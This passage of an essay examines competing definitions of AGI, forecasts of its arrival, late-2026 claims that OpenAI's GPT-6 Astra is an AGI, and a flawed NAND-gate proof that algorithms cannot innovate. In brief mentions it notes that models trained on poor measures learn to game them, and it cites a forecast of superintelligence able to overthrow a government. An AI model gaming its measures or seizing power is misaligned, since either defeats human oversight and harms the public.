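Chollet's definition is the exception because it takes account of where the output comes from. It allows for whatever head start the designers supplied, so researchers could measure how much credit the system itself deserves. It doesn't require the head start to be zero, which seems right, because people have one too. The measuring is difficult because nobody knows how large a head start evolution gives a human baby, or how to compare it with the training of an LLM. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to test for this kind of efficiency.

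Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates breadth and skill separately. A system is either narrow or general, and its skill falls into one of five levels: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. "Competent" means at least as good as the median adult who has the skill. A system can be superhuman but narrow, like the protein-folding program AlphaFold, or general but only emerging, which is where Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in 2023. In a later DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), "AGI" on its own means a system at about the human median on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with the higher level "competent".

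*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI and scores AI systems against it as a percentage. The score covers ten areas worth ten points each, adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
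| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In the table, GPT-5 matches an educated adult at mathematics but scores zero for storing memories, the ability to learn something and still know it days later.

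The total depends heavily on how the ten scores are combined. Adding them lets strength in mathematics make up for the lack of memory. Multiplying them and taking the tenth root (the geometric mean) would give GPT-5 a total of 0%, because one of its scores is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, so nobody can choose a list that suits their own product, but people still decide how to weight the areas and how to adapt human tests to machines. The definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

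Legg and Hutter identified another weakness in this type of test years earlier, when discussing Bringsjord's proposal to call an agent intelligent if it excels at all the established tests of human intelligence. We can assume that a person who does well at number sequences and word puzzles can do other things too. But a machine might be a bundle of separate programs, each written for one type of question, and be useless at anything else. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of general intelligence if the system wasn't built for the test.

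OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People outside the field care about this kind of work, and the definition excludes systems that excel in exams but can't do a job. It's hard to apply, though. Much paid work is physical, so on a literal reading the definition seems to require good robots as well as good software. Paid work also changes. If machines make some kind of work almost free, it's unclear whether that work still counts as economically valuable, or whether the machines must now outperform humans at whatever work people do next. The definition also counts a paid nanny's work but not the same work done by a parent at home.

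### One system, several verdicts

The table below applies these definitions to GPT-5. Stronger models have since overtaken it, but it has the advantage of a published score.

| Definition | Is GPT-5 an AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | The score has no pass mark, and nobody can compute it exactly |
| Chollet | Unclear | It acquired many skills, but from far more text than a person could ever read |
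| DeepMind's levels | Yes, at least at the "emerging" level | It is broad, and at least as good as an unskilled person at most mental tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | They write in 2026 that models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, 57% of the way | It lacks long-term memory and is weak in several other areas |
| OpenAI's charter | No | It could not do most paid work better than people, and it needed supervision |

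Two people could agree about everything GPT-5 can and can't do and still disagree about whether it's an AGI, because they define AGI differently. This happens in most public arguments about whether AGI has arrived, so it helps to ask which definition someone is using before asking for their evidence.

### General at what?

Some researchers conclude from this confusion that there is no general intelligence to define. Their argument is stronger than it first sounds, and it starts with the formula that seemed to avoid the problem.

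Legg and Hutter's formula includes every environment that a computer could simulate, but how much each one counts still depends on the choice of programming language. The weights are based on program length, which varies between languages. Chess, for example, is simple in a language with a one-word command for it. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the languages were simple.

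Leike and Hutter later showed how large the effect can be. They describe a world in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. In a language contrived for the purpose, this world is so simple that it gets 99% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.01. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score in some language. As a result, they call Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Hutter himself helped define, "entirely subjective". They acknowledge that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones.

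Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, generalizes this difficulty, arguing that "this system is an AGI" is an incomplete sentence, like "this town is to the north". To complete it, we have to name a set of possible tasks, how often each one comes up, a measure of success, and a budget of time, memory and computing power. We need all four before we can check whether the system meets Majumdar's nine conditions, which include breadth, learning quickly, and coping with small changes to a task.

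A system's overall success rate depends on how often each task comes up. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of translation jobs and 5% of household repairs. If nine jobs in ten are translations, it succeeds 86% of the time. If nine in ten are repairs, the same system succeeds 14% of the time. The computing budget also matters. With unlimited computing power, something close to AIXI would be the most capable agent, but on any real computer it would take too long to choose even its first action.

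Majumdar claims more than the proof shows. The paper states that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI, but the proof only covers changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, and a system fails on none of the current ones, more than 5% of the mix has to change before the proof applies. Majumdar also argues that no computer program can certify AGI correctly in every case. Even if this is right, it doesn't make the term meaningless, because "adds correctly" has a meaning even though no program can check, for every possible program, whether it adds correctly.

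Even with these corrections, a claim about generality needs a set of tasks and a budget, but that is a reason to state them, not to abandon the concept. For example, a car's fuel consumption depends on how and where someone drives it, so manufacturers quote a figure for a standard test route. Definitions with a human benchmark do something similar. Majumdar replies that "human-level" is too vague, because people differ so much in ability, education and the tools they have. Genewein and colleagues also recognize that the benchmark moves as better technology lets people do more, so they fix it at roughly the median individual alive today. That choice is a little arbitrary, but it is specific enough to debate.

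### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue against using humans as the benchmark for general intelligence, because people aren't general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution equipped us for the problems our ancestors faced, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is good at chess only by human standards. Compared with ordinary chess software, all humans are bad at it. Most people also can't navigate by echo, as bats do.

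They also argue from the "no free lunch" theorem in mathematics, under which no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. A method does well on some problems only by doing worse on others, so no method can be best at everything. Because time and energy are also limited, they expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. For example, an AI that has to predict how proteins fold and also do laundry probably won't predict protein folding as well as one that does nothing else.

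They would therefore replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun's version of the argument in December 2025, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that no one is good at everything, but argued that a brain, like a universal computer, could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people don't have enough of these, so we can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

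They have the stronger argument there, because a brain's limited lifetime matters as much as what it could do with endless notebooks. But it doesn't follow that nothing is general. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner can't do brain surgery. We call them general because they cover much more than a cheese shop or a heart surgeon does. In that ordinary sense, a person who can cook, drive, argue, comfort a friend and learn a new job is much more general than Deep Blue, even if both can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

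The theorem also proves less than it seems to, because it gives equal weight to all possible problems, and most of those have no learnable pattern. The real world has many patterns. Legg and Hutter build in this assumption by giving more weight to simple environments, and with such weights some agents do better than others on average.

The definition that Goldfeder and colleagues propose also has trouble meeting their own standards, which require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. It depends on which tasks are useful, but they leave "useful" undefined. It also requires that one system be able to surpass people at *any* human task, given time to adapt, which is more ambitious than the OpenAI definition they reject. Their proposal looks a lot like AGI with the emphasis on learning, and they say that Chollet's definition is the closest to it. That emphasis may well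 be right. The claim that specialists will outperform generalists may be right too, but it is advice about what to build and doesn't show that generality is an illusion.

### Who the term serves

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object instead that the term serves the people who sell AI. The table of verdicts gives this some support. With so many definitions available, a company can claim to be close to AGI when it wants investment, then use a stricter definition when customers ask why the product still makes mistakes. It also suits OpenAI to measure progress in its charter by work that employers pay for, since it hopes to sell to employers.

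This is a good reason to distrust announcements, but a weaker reason to drop the concept. Goertzel wanted the term for a book on an unfashionable subject and had little to sell. A word that helps sellers can still mean something. "Organic" helps sell vegetables, and governments responded by specifying what farmers must do before they can use the word.

### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared progress towards AGI to driving to the Bay Area. People disagree about where the Bay Area begins, and only some of them include Santa Cruz. But a driver heading north from Los Angeles can still tell that she is getting closer, and nobody will dispute that she has arrived once she is in the middle of San Francisco. In the same way, people can recognize progress towards AGI without agreeing on exactly where it begins. Genewein and colleagues rely on the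 same idea when they treat intelligence as a continuum and decline to set an exact threshold for AGI.

The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a good test of this reply. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten areas and better in seven, so its overall score is never lower, whatever weights we give the areas. The objection that generality depends on the mix of tasks is correct, but we can still say which of these two models is more general across these abilities.

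The choice of weights affects how far we think there is left to go. With equal weights, the score rose from 27% to 57% in about two years. If storing new memories matters most, there was hardly any progress.

A vague boundary also causes trouble whenever something depends on the moment of arrival. Two people betting on when the driver will reach the Bay Area must first agree on where it starts, and forecasts, contracts and laws that mention AGI must likewise define it. Majumdar calls predictions of the year AGI will arrive "category errors". That is about right for forecasters who give a year without a definition, but too harsh on those who say exactly what they are predicting.

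The comparison is weakest in assuming that everyone is driving to the same place. San Francisco and Oakland are close together, so a driver from Los Angeles can put off choosing between them, but the definitions of AGI may be further apart. If a company made its models better at paid work by training them on ever more examples of each job, it would get closer to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, but it might get no closer on Chollet's definition, because the extra skill would come from extra practice.

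## The case that general intelligence is achievable or already achieved

"AGI is achievable" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that AGI is possible in principle, because no law of logic or physics forbids it. A stronger claim is that the methods engineers already use will produce it, and the strongest is that they already have. People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

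### Possible in principle

The main argument starts from the brain:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and people think by means of it.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as we like, given enough time and memory.
3. So a universal computer can simulate a human brain, together with the body and surroundings it needs.
4. An accurate enough simulation would handle questions and problems about as well as the brain does.
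5. So nothing forbids a machine with general intelligence.

Dualists, who think the mind is something over and above the body, reject step 1, but most scientists accept it. Step 2 is a conjecture called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The original Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, was that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind. An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum one to any accuracy, though usually far more slowly.

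The principle fits known physics, but physicists have no complete theory of nature to check it against. A natural process that no computer could imitate would refute it. If brains relied on such a process, AGI might be impossible on a digital computer, but engineers might still be able to build it in another machine that used the same process. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object instead that nobody could write down the mathematics needed to simulate the brain.

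Some people doubt step 4 because simulating something doesn't always produce it. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, replies that simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A computer that writes music in the style of Bach is still writing music, even if the music is bad. Solving a problem seems more like writing music than like raining, so this is a good answer for the abilities that most definitions of AGI require, though perhaps not for consciousness.

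Rapaport defends a more cautious conclusion, that no *known* logical or mathematical reason prevents AI from succeeding. He argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical argument could prove that thinking isn't computable. Mathematicians accept such a proof for the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will ever finish, but no proof about thinking has won similar acceptance. The lack of an impossibility proof doesn't prove that AI can succeed, however, and Rapaport sets physical limits aside.

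The conclusion in step 5 sets no limit on the time or memory a simulation would need, because step 2 allows unlimited amounts of both. To describe 300 interacting particles with two quantum states each, an ordinary computer may have to store 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90. The visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A brain has about 10^26 atoms. Few researchers think a simulation would need that much detail, and one that tracked only the signals between neurons would need far less time and memory, but nobody knows how much detail is enough. The brain itself runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't have to use much power.

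On the strict reading of "no prescribed logic", a system must follow no fixed algorithm at any level. If step 2 of the argument is true, a fixed algorithm could reproduce everything a brain does, so human intelligence would be no evidence that general intelligence must work without one.

### Whether present methods will get there

Current methods train large neural networks on text and then on tasks with a reward, and companies use more computing power for this each year. Some people who follow the work closely expect these methods to produce general intelligence within a few years, while others expect it to take decades.

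The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has shortened his forecast for AGI. On the Limitless Podcast he once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

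Patel argues that today's models only have to become good at AI research, because they would then find whatever they still lack, even if getting bigger isn't enough to make them general. He thinks they will become good at it because they have improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematical proofs, and he thinks AI research is largely that kind of task. For example, a researcher can test a new training recipe by measuring how well the model predicts text it has never seen.

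The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has done well at proofs but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts much of this but thinks it matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want recipes that work rather than theory for its own sake. He adds that persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields can achieve a lot. His example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier from ideas already known. That is easier to see in hindsight, though, and someone still had to pick out the right ideas.

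Patel also points to signs that AI is already speeding up its own development:

- METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the gain probably came from using AI.
- Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.
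- At OpenAI, the heaviest 10% of AI users among the researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

METR's finding is the strongest of the three, because the OpenAI figure measures how much researchers use AI, not how much they get done with it. But METR's finding is still well short of what Patel's forecast requires. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he imagines AI compressing as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year. Those models came out about six years apart, so progress would have to be about six times as fast as it was then. A doubling on well-scoped tasks is a large step, but it doesn't show that the rest of the speedup will follow.

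One objection Patel discusses there comes from Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work of making AGI lies in deciding what to measure. Models trained against a poor measure learn to game it. Patel replied that good measures of general ability exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. He also described a study of models and data from 2019 to 2026, which found that better training data explained more of the progress than better network designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. Patel's reply is reasonable for the early stages of training, but it's less clear that it covers jobs where people disagree about what counts as good work.

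### Why some expect decades

The disagreement depends heavily on whether advances in AI would keep speeding up AI research. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil described the central idea as a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of computing power stays fixed but better AI uses it more efficiently to make still better AI, and this loop might produce ten years of progress in six months.

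Such a loop takes off only if each improvement comes faster than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If each later doubling takes 30% less time than the last, ten doublings take a little over three years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If each takes 20% more time, because the easy ideas run out, ten doublings take about 26 years. AI does more and more of the research in both cases, so its help today doesn't show which case we are in.

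Erdil thinks the evidence for a runaway loop is too weak to make it likely, and gives it a chance of perhaps 10–20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the argument for a slower transition drew on the Industrial Revolution, which needed new forms of agriculture, transport, law and finance as well as horsepower. Very smart AI would likewise be only one of many changes needed before machines transform an economy. This is a good reason to expect the effects of AGI to be slow, but a weaker reason to think that AGI itself is far away, because AGI could exist before the other changes happen.

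Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. He expects current weaknesses, such as the amount of data models need, to disappear fairly quickly after that. The safety researcher Paul Christiano also thinks it could happen soon, according to Patel's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

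| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, earlier | AGI | 60% by 2040 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |

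Most of these forecasts are about something more demanding than AGI. A system that beats every expert in every field would count as AGI for Genewein and colleagues, who require only roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo must therefore think AGI in that sense is at least as likely by 2029 as the explosion he predicts. Erdil's date of 2040 is for full automation, which presumably includes physical work and a great deal of building, so it isn't a forecast that AGI is 14 years away. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

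We should put only limited weight on any of these numbers. Patel's estimate moved by years in about three months. That is to his credit if the evidence changed as much as he thinks, but it also suggests that his estimate could move again in another three months.

### The claim that it is already here

The best-known early argument that AGI already exists is *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford. They argued that the chatbots of the time had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They considered the models general in five respects: the topics the models could discuss, the tasks they could do, the kinds of input they could handle (such as text, images and sound), the languages they could use, and their ability to take instructions.

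Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasize instructions, because a model can learn a new task from the prompt without further training. One of their examples asks for "equiantonyms", which they define as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model that answers "give" and "take" has done a task its makers probably never thought of. They see this ability as what separates these models from narrow AI, which does only the tasks its engineers had in mind.

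This resembles the view that general intelligence works without a prescribed logic, but they don't require a system to lack one. They distinguish empirical criticisms, that a method won't work, from "prescriptive" ones, that a system must be built in a certain way even if it passes every test. They reject prescriptive criticisms, which would include refusing to call a machine with broad abilities AGI because its logic was written by hand.

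"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" compares the chatbots of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. The comparison is a good reply to the objection that frequent mistakes rule out generality. But ENIAC's generality was easier to establish, because it came from specific features such as conditional instructions, which let the machine choose its next step according to an earlier result. No single feature of an LLM guarantees that it can do the next task someone thinks of. The paper also says that general intelligence is continuous and must be scored on many dimensions, which makes it harder to say that the models of 2023 had crossed a threshold into general intelligence.

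The psychologist Gary Marcus replied about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), recalling that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. That history is a reason for caution, but we can't judge what a chatbot could do in 2023 from a bad prediction made decades earlier.

Agüera y Arcas repeated the claim in September 2026, telling Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. Predicting the next word well requires a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. In people, reasoning can survive the loss of language, since some who lose it through brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas thinks this doesn't count against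 LLMs, because language and reasoning aren't cleanly separate in LLMs.

His wider theory makes the conclusion easier to reach. According to the Poggio Lab at MIT's summary of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he defines intelligence as prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. LLMs make predictions, so under this definition they must have some intelligence, but showing that it is general still requires evidence.

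Two other AGI pioneers told Musser that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet, and should learn much better than we do from much less. Goertzel says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. Bach's complaint is close to Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns. Goertzel's standard seems too high for AGI, because most people also can't do anything that he couldn't.

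### If people are general, so are the models

Four academics at the University of California San Diego made a more careful version of the case in *Nature* in February 2026. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Johnson reports for the university that they concluded that if individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do too.

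Their definition requires breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. They don't require a system to be perfect, to do everything, to work like a human brain or to surpass people, because no individual person would meet all of those conditions. They then consider three levels of evidence:

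1. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and his colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two levels. They don't require the third for general intelligence, since very few people have reached it. On the first level, Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people for human. GPT-4.5 therefore passed the test, but the result also suggests that the test rewards seeming human.

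Some proponents answer the usual objections by pointing out that people can have the same limitations. LLMs invent facts, but people also have false memories. LLMs have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. This argument is effective against anyone who holds machines to a higher standard than people.

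The method works less well for memory. None of the three levels, as Johnson describes them, covers whether a system can remember what it learned days earlier. Hawking could, while GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Defenders could point instead to Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form new long-term memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. His scores on intelligence tests stayed normal, and it would be strange to say he had no general intelligence. But he needed other people's help for the rest of his life. His case suggests that someone who can't form such memories can still be intelligent, but can't do most jobs independently. Chen and his colleagues may therefore be right about intelligence even if the models they discuss don't meet OpenAI's definition, which is about work.

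### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In a demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks from the website The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. If AGI is a spiritual concept, nobody can test whether a model has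 achieved it, so a claim to have achieved it can't be disproved.

Brockman came closer to giving a standard for AGI in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery. According to Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he thought that OpenAI's previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. A survey could check that, although it would measure people's opinions as much as the models' ability.

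Brockman also said in that interview that OpenAI had spent part of the year writing out "skills" that showed its models the right way to do things inside the company. OpenAI found that some of these skills made Astra perform worse, because the model could find better methods than the ones people had written. This is the company's account of its own product, but it's a good example of a prescribed procedure interfering with a learned one.

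Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI and wrote that "AGI has arrived". His post, which the Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) prints in full, gives only two reasons, the number of Nvidia chips behind Astra and the speed of progress since ChatGPT. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents. In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks, a standard that the chess computer Deep Blue would also meet.

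The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, examined both men's statements a week after the release in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, while noting that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

Astra did very well on some tests. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can use a computer. It scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, depending on the set-up. However, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

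Other tests on the list are harder to pass with a computer alone. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and in Nils Nilsson's employment test, it must do the jobs that people are paid for. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus brought these up in his reply to Huang. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

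The Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. This is reasonable for the Turing test, since a newer model can probably converse at least as well. It makes less sense for the Lovelace Test, which depends on what the designers of a particular machine can explain. The Society is more careful about mathematics. OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the two statements, but it says a stronger internal model produced the proof and Astra helped to check it. A company whose separate systems can together do many things doesn't necessarily have one general system.

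### The definition each claim needs

| Speaker | Definition that would make the claim true | What a stricter definition would add |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Some competence at nearly any task that people can set in words and score | Efficient learning, as in Chollet's definition |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad ability comparable to an individual person's, with no need for lasting memory | The ability to store new memories, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' test |
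| Brockman | Whatever most people would accept as AGI, if they accept Astra | Outperforming people at most paid work, as in OpenAI's own charter |
| Huang | Useful work on certain tasks | Breadth, which nearly every definition requires |

The first two claims are the easiest to defend, because they come with definitions that a reader can check the models against. Brockman's claim could be true under a definition such as the one Morris and colleagues describe as common, a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, but that would depend on which tasks count. Astra's test results are impressive, but they don't show that it outperforms people at most paid work, much of which is physical.

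Patel uses a stricter standard than any of the four. He expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, but in late November he still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it couldn't do his video editor's job.

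## The case that no algorithm can exceed what was put into it

Patel's complaint about GPT-6 concerns one model, and a later one might edit his videos well. Some critics make a claim that no later model could overturn, arguing from logic that an algorithm can never get beyond what people put into it, however big it is and however long it trains. They offer a proof of Lovelace's objection, and Rapaport thinks the sceptics lack a valid one.

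### A proof about new functions

Mappouras and Rossides (2025) make the most direct attempt to prove that no algorithm can exceed what was put into it, in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*. They define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field in a way that unlocks "new and previously unknown functional capabilities". Formally, a system has a set of functions that turn inputs into outputs, and it counts as AGI if it can produce an output by a function that was not already in the set. For example, a calculator that could only add and multiply would have to start taking square roots without anyone giving it a routine for them. Mappouras and Rossides say they have proved that no algorithm can do this.

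Their argument treats an algorithm as a circuit of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 0 if both are 1, and otherwise it outputs 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of these gates alone. The proof then goes:

1. Every algorithm is equivalent to a finite circuit of NAND gates.
2. One gate alone isn't AGI, because it only ever does NAND.
3. Suppose some larger circuit is AGI. Then there is a smallest such circuit, with k gates.
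4. Split it into a part with k − 1 gates and a part with one gate.
5. The part with k − 1 gates isn't AGI, because k was the smallest number that would do. The single gate isn't AGI either.
6. So the whole circuit isn't AGI, which contradicts step 3.

Step 1 is slightly inaccurate because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, while an algorithm such as long division works on numbers of any length. This matters little, since a real computer with limited memory, running for a limited time, is equivalent to a finite circuit. The serious mistake is in step 6, which assumes that the whole can't have a property if neither part has it.

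A very small circuit shows that this assumption is false. Exclusive-or, or XOR, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. Four NAND gates can compute it:

| a | b | Gate 1: NAND of a and b | Gate 2: NAND of a and gate 1 | Gate 3: NAND of b and gate 1 | Gate 4: NAND of gates 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
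| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three NAND gates aren't enough to compute XOR. A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. XOR is 0 when a and b are both 1, so both inputs to the last gate must be 1 in that case. The first gate's only inputs are a and b, so it outputs 0 in that case and can't feed the last gate. Neither a nor b can feed the last gate directly, because XOR is also 0 when both are 0. Both of the last gate's inputs must therefore come from the middle gate, which means the last gate just inverts the middle gate's output. The middle gate must then output 0 whenever a and b differ, so both its inputs must be 1 in both of those cases. Neither a nor b is 1 in both, so both inputs must come from the first gate, and the middle gate just inverts the first gate's output. The two inversions cancel out, so the first gate would have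 to compute XOR alone, which no NAND gate can do.

The six steps lead to a false conclusion if "computes XOR" replaces "is AGI". The smallest XOR circuit has four gates. Neither a three-gate part nor a single gate computes XOR, so by step 6 the whole circuit doesn't either, but the table shows that it does. The same reasoning would rule out circuits that play chess or run a spreadsheet.

### If combinations don't count

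Mappouras and Rossides would probably reply that XOR isn't new. They accept that AI models can show "combinations and permutations" of capabilities they already have, and XOR is only a combination of NANDs.

This reply saves their conclusion but makes the proof unnecessary. Everything a digital computer does is a combination of NANDs or other equally simple operations. If no combination counts as new, then by definition nothing a computer does can be new, even if it cures a disease. The strict reading of "no prescribed logic" has the same problem, because it makes AGI on a computer impossible by definition.

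They could instead compare what a program can do now with what it could do when it started. The claim is then no longer empty, but it looks false. Before training, a network like the one that adds modulo 113 gets about one sum in 113 right, by chance, but the trained network got nearly all of them right. The learning rule, the starting weights and the examples together determined that result, and in that sense the ability was already present in them. But the hundredth Bernoulli number was already present in Lovelace's cards in the same sense, and people would still have learned something they didn't know by running the cards.

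The argument would also imply that people, including Isaac Newton, are not intelligent. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that simplified neurons can act as logic gates. No single neuron could have discovered gravity. If one neuron is removed from the smallest group that can innovate, neither that neuron nor the rest of the group can innovate, so by step 6 the whole group can't either.

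Step 6 would still apply to Newton even if the brain didn't run an algorithm. Mappouras takes that possibility seriously in ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026), a podcast interview about an earlier paper of his. He says that if intelligence is an algorithm, people will eventually build it, and if it isn't, there must be something else in us. But the splitting argument needs only a finite number of parts, so it works just as well, or as badly, if the parts don't compute anything. The proof also gives no reason why combinations of neurons could be new while combinations of gates can't.

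### A better test from the same author

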